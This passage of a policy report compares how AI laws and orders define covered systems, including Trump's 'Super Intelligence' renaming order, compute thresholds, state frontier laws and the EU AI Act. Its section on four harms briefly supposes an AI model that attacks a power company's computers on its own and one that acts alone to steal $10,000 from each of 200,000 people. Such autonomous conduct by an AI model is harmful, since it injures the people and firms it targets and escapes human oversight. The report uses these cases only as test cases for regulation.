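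The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Trump's order of 29 September

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". He then asked his followers on his social network, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes were for "super intelligence", and that the order cites no other consultation.

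A week after the speech, he signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms where the order applies. The order's stated reason for the name is that today's most advanced systems do much more than imitate human intelligence.

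The order defines Super Intelligence as the technologies "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code. That section covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives people set. The definition therefore includes programs that estimate house prices or rank job applicants, not only advanced systems.

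The renaming left the legal scope of federal AI policy unchanged for three reasons:

- Trump's January 2025 order on AI, in the Federal Register (2025), had defined "artificial intelligence" by the same section, so the new name applies to the same systems.
- The September order does not alter existing regulations, contracts or grants. Trump's June 2026 order on "covered frontier models", for example, keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.
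- Only Congress can amend a statute, and the order applies only as far as the law allows.

The law firm Wiley reached the same conclusion in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), but warned that federal terms might diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies that may not always refer to the same systems.

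### The definition due in 60 days

The order could still lead to a change in scope. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose legislation defining Super Intelligence. He also had to consider changes to the statutory definition of AI and recommend any further executive action. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page tracking the order, puts the deadline at 28 November.

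No proposal appears to have become public by early December. On 6 December Giella was still using the existing statute to explain the term. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to submit a proposal to the president, not to publish it.

If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and kept the old definition, the law would cover the same systems as before. If Congress instead replaced the definition of AI throughout federal law with one that covered only systems that perform as well as human experts, simple hiring tools would fall outside provisions that now include them. Wiley lists the CHIPS and Science Act and the statutes behind federal AI research and standards among the laws that might need amending.

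### Who adopted the new name

On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted on 1 December that from the following year Congress would not say "SI" either, except for a frontier language model that is close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or has reached it. Lieu was defending the usual meaning of "superintelligence" as well as the old name for AI, since his exception would make little sense if the term already covered all AI.

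Federal agencies have mostly complied, though not consistently. Giella found a State Department page that described an agreement on AI supply chains as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. Some of the inconsistency is unavoidable because the order does not rename existing projects.

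The change on the government's main AI website was more thorough. On 2 October, Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" on AI.gov and none of "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site was titled SI.gov and did not use "AI" at all. The White House fact sheet on the order also applies the new term to the past, referring to the Biden administration's "SI policies", which a reader could easily mistake for policies on superhuman machines.

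### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On the day of the order, technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, calls a voluntary framework for self-regulation. The accord is separate from the order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The two are easy to confuse because, according to Stanciuc, the pages of the order that Trump posted online also carried the signatures of six technology leaders. Those signatures did not add to the order's legal force, since an executive order needs only the president's signature.

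Two months later, Reuters gave the clearest account of what the companies had promised. It reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

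These promises concern how a company is run, and the reported terms include no threshold of compute or capability. Nvidia is on the list, although it is best known for making chips. The accord's scope seems to depend mainly on which companies signed, and it is less clear which of their systems the auditors will examine. If "Super Intelligence" means the same in the accord as in the order, Meta's auditor could examine the software that selects advertisements as well as its most advanced models. But the accord may define the term differently, and the White House had not posted the accord's text by 5 October, according to Inside the Suits. The White House commitments of 2023 were public, so critics could examine their wording.

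### Does the new name make a ban harder?

The renaming creates no legal obstacle to a ban, because the order does not bind Congress, which can define a term however it likes in an act. The Sanders-Casar bill uses the phrase "artificial superintelligence" and defines it separately. Drafting would be more awkward if Congress also enacted a definition of "Super Intelligence" that covered all AI, because federal law would have two nearly identical terms with very different meanings. Drafters could avoid the problem by choosing another term for the systems they want to ban.

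There is better evidence that the new name makes statements about AI ambiguous. On 6 November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". By his order's definition, this means only that he supports AI, but in the usual sense of the word it means he supports the technology Sanders wants to ban. Two days later CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump described China's president, Xi Jinping, as "all in to SI, as I call it". Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits on AI with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence, and negotiators would need to know which meaning each side intended.

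This ambiguity might weaken support for a ban, but that is conjecture. Voters who hear that Congress may ban superintelligence could think the word means ChatGPT and oppose the bill for that reason. They could also conclude that superintelligence already exists and is harmless. *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (Thorne, 2026) quotes a similar warning from ChatGPT, which said, when asked about the two names, that the word can make a prediction "sound like a description of an existing reality".

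The name might also have the opposite effect and make people more cautious, because "super" sounds more powerful than "artificial". Trump said on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". A survey could test these guesses by describing the same ban to different groups under each name. So far the renaming has not stopped the campaign for a ban, and Sanders repeated his call for one in early December.

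Trump's order and the bill's sponsors have both caused confusion. The sponsors' summary stretched "superintelligence" to include systems that only match people, and their list of precursor traits extends the ban to even weaker systems. Opponents can quote those provisions to portray the bill as a ban on ordinary chatbots, without mentioning the order.

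## The same models and harms tested against every definition

Whether a rule covers a model depends heavily on which definition it uses. To compare them, take five imaginary models, all closed-source and on sale in both California and the EU:

- **A** is a general chatbot model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, as many as the largest Llama 3.
- **B** is a general model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations by a company with $50 million in annual revenue.
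- **C** is a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from a leading one. Its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, so it took 5.4 × 10^24 operations.
- **D** is a protein model trained with 1.2 × 10^23 operations.
- **E** is a small program that ranks job applicants.

| Definition | A: 3.8 × 10^25 | B: just above 10^26 | C: distilled | D: biology | E: hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties, more if designated | Probably none | High-risk duties |
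| White paper on frontier AI, 2023 | If it could be dangerous | If it could be dangerous | If it could be dangerous | No | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | If it matches the best models | If it matches the best models | If it matches the best models | No | No |
| Biden's order, 2023 (revoked) | No | Must report | No | Must report | No |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | No | Yes at 2024 prices, no at 2026 prices | No | No | No |
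| SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws | No | Basic duties | No | No | No |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | If it passes a secret cyber threshold | If it passes a secret cyber threshold | If it passes a secret cyber threshold | Very unlikely | No |
| Sanders-Casar bill | If it has a banned trait | If it has a banned trait | If it has a banned trait | Possibly, for weapons "uplift" | No |

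The table has no row for company safety frameworks because each applies only to that company's own models, and its requirements depend on how those models perform in tests.

Model A is above the EU's threshold but below every American one. The duties that apply to model B depend on its developer's finances. The developer has only the basic duties in California and none under the federal draft, which exempts companies earning $50 million or less. At the prices assumed earlier, training B would have cost about $110 million in 2024 but only about $55 million 2.1 years later, too little for SB 1047 to cover the model.

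No compute threshold in the table covers C. New York's first text would have covered it, because it included distilled models that cost more than $5 million, and C would have cost $5.4 million at 2024 prices. The European Commission can still designate C, but only if someone notices that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

Biden's order was the only one with a numerical threshold meant for models like D. E is covered only by the EU's rules on high-risk systems, which apply regardless of a model's size.

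### Four harms

The second comparison uses four harms. In the first, a model attacks a power company's computers on its own and causes $700 million in damage, but nobody is hurt. In the second, a model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon that seriously injures 60 people. In the third, employers' hiring tools discriminate against a million applicants. In the fourth, a model acting on its own steals $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, or $2 billion in total.

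| Definition | Cyberattack, $700 million | Weapon, 60 injured | Discrimination, a million people | Small frauds, $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Only if specific to advanced capabilities | Possibly |
| EU rules on high-risk systems | No | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, 2026 | Too small | Too small | No | Too small |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Not listed |
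| SB 1047, final text | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| SB 53 | No | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Yes, if the model passes the threshold | No | No | No |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Unclear | Yes, as "uplift" | No | Possibly, as deception |

The cyberattack exceeds SB 1047's threshold of $500 million but not SB 53's threshold of $1 billion. The weapon counts under SB 53, but would not have counted under the July 2025 version of that bill or the first version of New York's bill, which both set the threshold at 100 people instead of 50. It is unclear whether 60 injuries would be "mass casualties" under SB 1047.

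It is doubtful that the frauds would qualify under SB 53, which requires the harm to come from a single incident. SB 1047 had no such condition, so $2 billion in thefts by a model under little human supervision would have qualified. In the EU, the frauds might count as harmful manipulation, or as an unlisted risk that the provider identifies for itself.

All four harms are far below the scale in OpenAI's framework, and none would destabilise global systems in Anthropic's sense. But both companies test whether their models can help with chemical weapons, so they might detect the model's ability to cause the second harm even though 60 injuries would not be a "severe" or "catastrophic" outcome.

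No American definition in the table covers the discrimination. If each rejected applicant lost $5,000 in wages, the total would be $5 billion, five times SB 53's limit, but lost wages are not damage to property, and biased hiring is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that choosing which risks to measure involves judging whose interests matter most, and that such choices can reproduce existing inequalities. A threshold based on deaths, injuries and property damage supports that argument because it does not count lost job opportunities.

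### How many models exceed the thresholds

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Another 22 were probably below that threshold, but Epoch could not rule out that they had reached it. It found no image-generation, biology, audio or game-playing models above 10^25.

Many of these figures are rough. When developers published too little information, Epoch AI often estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when checked against models with known compute. Its estimate for Claude 3 Opus was 1.6 × 10^25, and an error of that size could put the true figure at 0.7 × 10^25, below the EU's threshold. Claude Opus 4 was estimated at between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so outsiders could not tell whether it exceeded California's threshold.

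Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed compute threshold will grow quickly. It assumes that compute for the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year and that developers publish more models each year.

| Models above 10^26 operations | Low scenario | Middle scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
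| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the low scenario, investment levels off after companies finish the computing clusters already under construction. In the high scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030 and many more developers train models near the frontier.

These figures cover only "notable" models, such as those widely cited or those that set a new standard of performance. They also count a model and any versions developers later train from it as one, such as DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1. The omissions matter most for low thresholds. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely above 10^23 operations, the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, but only 156 were notable.

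Another 2025 forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. It is not fully independent, because its main dataset also comes from Epoch AI.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pressing the Commission in July 2025 to raise the EU's threshold because they wanted to reduce the burden on local companies. Epoch AI's estimates for Mistral's two largest models at the time were 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25, so even a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have removed the compute presumption for both. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to one.

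### Why training compute is a weakening measure

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that once took 10^26 operations would take fewer than 10^25 after about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. Eventually someone might be able to train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for governments to monitor, or even on a single consumer chip.

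Over time, a regulator who wants to keep the number of covered models small must raise the threshold, while one who wants to keep covering a particular dangerous ability must lower it. The choice depends on what the law is for. A model that can help a novice make a chemical weapon is no less dangerous when a hundred others can do the same, which favours a falling threshold. If the danger comes mainly from new abilities that nobody yet understands, the threshold can rise with the best models. The state laws based on SB 53 refer to both kinds of danger, because they define a dangerous outcome in absolute terms but call the models that might cause it "frontier", which suggests a comparison with other models.

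A developer can also avoid most of the training by starting from an existing model. Besides distillation, Maldonado lists quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them. Both make the model cheaper to run while keeping much of what it can do.

Compute thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses to answer a question. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, or 2 × 10^14 for a 1,000-token answer. If the user asks for a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each and keeps the best, the answer takes 2 × 10^17 operations, a thousand times as many. The result may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same.

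*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) gives the extreme example of OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which combined 88 hours of computation with human insight that narrowed the search. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a developer might get the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations from one trained with 10^24 by using more compute each time someone runs it. The hundredfold difference is illustrative rather than measured, but it would put the smaller model below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

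In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) feared that frontier laws would lose their effect if companies stopped improving models mainly through larger initial training runs. In early 2025, Caputo saw signs that this was happening, partly because good training text was running short. The Commission's guidelines partly address this concern by counting the compute used in later training, but not the compute used to answer customers' questions.

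### First filters and moving definitions

Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds as a first filter holds up against part of this criticism. If the filter catches too many models, regulators can exempt the harmless ones after testing. But they won't examine a dangerous model that the filter misses. The defence therefore works for A, which might turn out to be harmless, but not for C or D. Ansari likewise considers thresholds useful for finding models to examine but not sufficient regulation on their own.

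Ansari also assessed 20 ways of regulating the use of AI models, such as monitoring queries or limiting what software agents can do. The basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use. None was adequate against a technically capable state that ran the model itself. Monitoring every query would also intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring a few training runs.

A relative definition would keep the number of covered models roughly stable. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. A law could instead cover models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI's middle scenario has about 11 notable models that meet this test appearing in 2030, compared with a cumulative 235 above 10^26. But developers would need to know how much compute their rivals had used,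 which many companies keep secret. A model could also leave the category without becoming any safer.

In *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026), Maldonado and Sexton want definitions based on capabilities instead. Maldonado proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition in consultation with companies and update it regularly. Sexton, of the think tank Third Way, thinks compute is workable for now but wants federal officials to be able to adjust the threshold and designate individual models. Both proposals depend on tests that developers can understand and challenge, unlike the classified test in Trump's June order.

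The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a report by Chinese and international specialists, applies "frontier AI" to models "at the frontier of capability in general-purpose or specialized domains" and to agents and robots built on them. It sets no numerical threshold, and the boundary can move when people give a system new tools or permissions, even if its underlying model stays the same.

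This definition could cover C if it performed well enough, and D if it were among the best protein models. It could also cover a software agent whose abilities come partly from its tools. It would make a poor legal test because it sets no numerical threshold, so two experts could disagree about whether a model was at the frontier. That matters less in a research report, where calling a model "frontier" imposes no duties on anyone.

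### Do "catastrophic" labels draw attention from everyday harms?

In the harm comparison, most of these definitions leave out discrimination. Some critics argue that talk of catastrophe makes governments neglect such harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps. First, talk of existential risk must have effects such as more hype and investment, or a more prominent role for technology executives. Second, those effects must draw attention away from present harms. The paper questions the first step because ChatGPT's success explains the hype and investment more simply. It also finds that companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. But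 it accepts that some distraction is possible when people speak only about abstract future systems and explicitly play down current problems.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three preregistered online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

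This table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed participants' answers. Significance takes into account how many comparisons the researchers made.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | Not reported | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
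| Impact of immediate harms if they occurred (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk without consistently making them less worried about immediate harms. The main exception was the second experiment, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms lower. The larger third experiment did not reproduce that result, though it had no British participants. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. All three experiments tested one brief exposure to headlines, so they don't show the effect of years of news coverage.

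A person can worry about both pandemics and biased hiring, but a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on one has less time for the other. Legislators also respond to lobbyists, party leaders and recent disasters, and agencies must divide a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open its effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Researchers could study that effect by comparing hearing time, staff and budgets for each kind of harm before and after 2023.

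Governments have so far narrowed the range of AI harms they address in some cases and widened it in others. Britain's AI Security Institute set bias aside, and the EU's code of practice dropped discrimination from its compulsory list of risks, but EU legislators later negotiated a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material.

### Terms matched to harms

Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Winters of the Consumer Federation of America object to broad labels for a different reason. Williams and Winters (2025), in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, argue that calling everything from spam filters to chatbots "AI" lets companies portray any bill as a threat to medical progress. They want each law to name a type of technology, the setting where people use it, or a particular harm. For instance, a law could:

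- make it a crime to create or distribute fake intimate images without the subject's consent
- require developers to test automated decision systems for accuracy and bias before using or selling them
- ban chatbots from conducting therapy

The second rule would cover E without any dispute about compute or catastrophe. None of these rules would help with the chemical weapon, but Williams and Winters' principle does not rule out a separate law for that. A law limited to large general-purpose models and weapons would arguably meet their standard. The term "Super Intelligence" clearly would not meet it, because the federal government now uses it for every kind of AI.

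In reply to complaints about frontier laws, Maldonado says they were never meant to protect privacy or civil rights. Other rules do that, including Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions, and Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act. Caputo also sees a benefit in separate layers of regulation, because regulators of housing or consumer protection can concentrate on what they know best.

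This reply is convincing only where the other laws exist and apply to the right company. A job applicant in Illinois has more protection than one in a state with no such law, and neither can use SB 53. The reply is weaker for the small frauds, because ordinary fraud law targets people who deceive others, and in this example a model acted alone. If no person intended the thefts, prosecutors might have nobody to charge, and SB 53 might not cover the thefts either.

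### Which terms have spread abroad

Legislators and officials outside the United States and China define "generative AI" more often than any other term. Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU. They found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a related class in 42 of these documents. Only South Africa, Peru and Switzerland had none. Just over two-thirds of the definitions did not mention the ability to do many different tasks, which is the central idea of the EU's term.

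Definitions of generative AI usually depend on what a model produces, such as text or images. Models A, B and C would therefore qualify, however much compute their developers used. A protein model might qualify if the definition covered any kind of content, but a hiring program that only ranks people would not. In 15 of the 17 jurisdictions with definitions, developers must compare their model with a written description, a list of content types or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability threshold and a power to designate individual models.

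The survey also shows why a copied term may not have the same effect. Only five binding texts define the class, two from Korea and one each from the EU, Australia and Brazil. The Brazilian text governs the courts' own use of AI. Across the sample, prohibitions concern what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so most would apply to a small model as readily as to a large one.

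"Frontier AI" has spread more as a description than as a legal category. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* repeats the definition from the Seoul commitments but says there is still no single agreed definition. Schwab and colleagues used California's threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which countries had a frontier developer. France had none by that test, although Sexton's list of seven frontier models, published three months earlier, included the French model Mistral Large 3.
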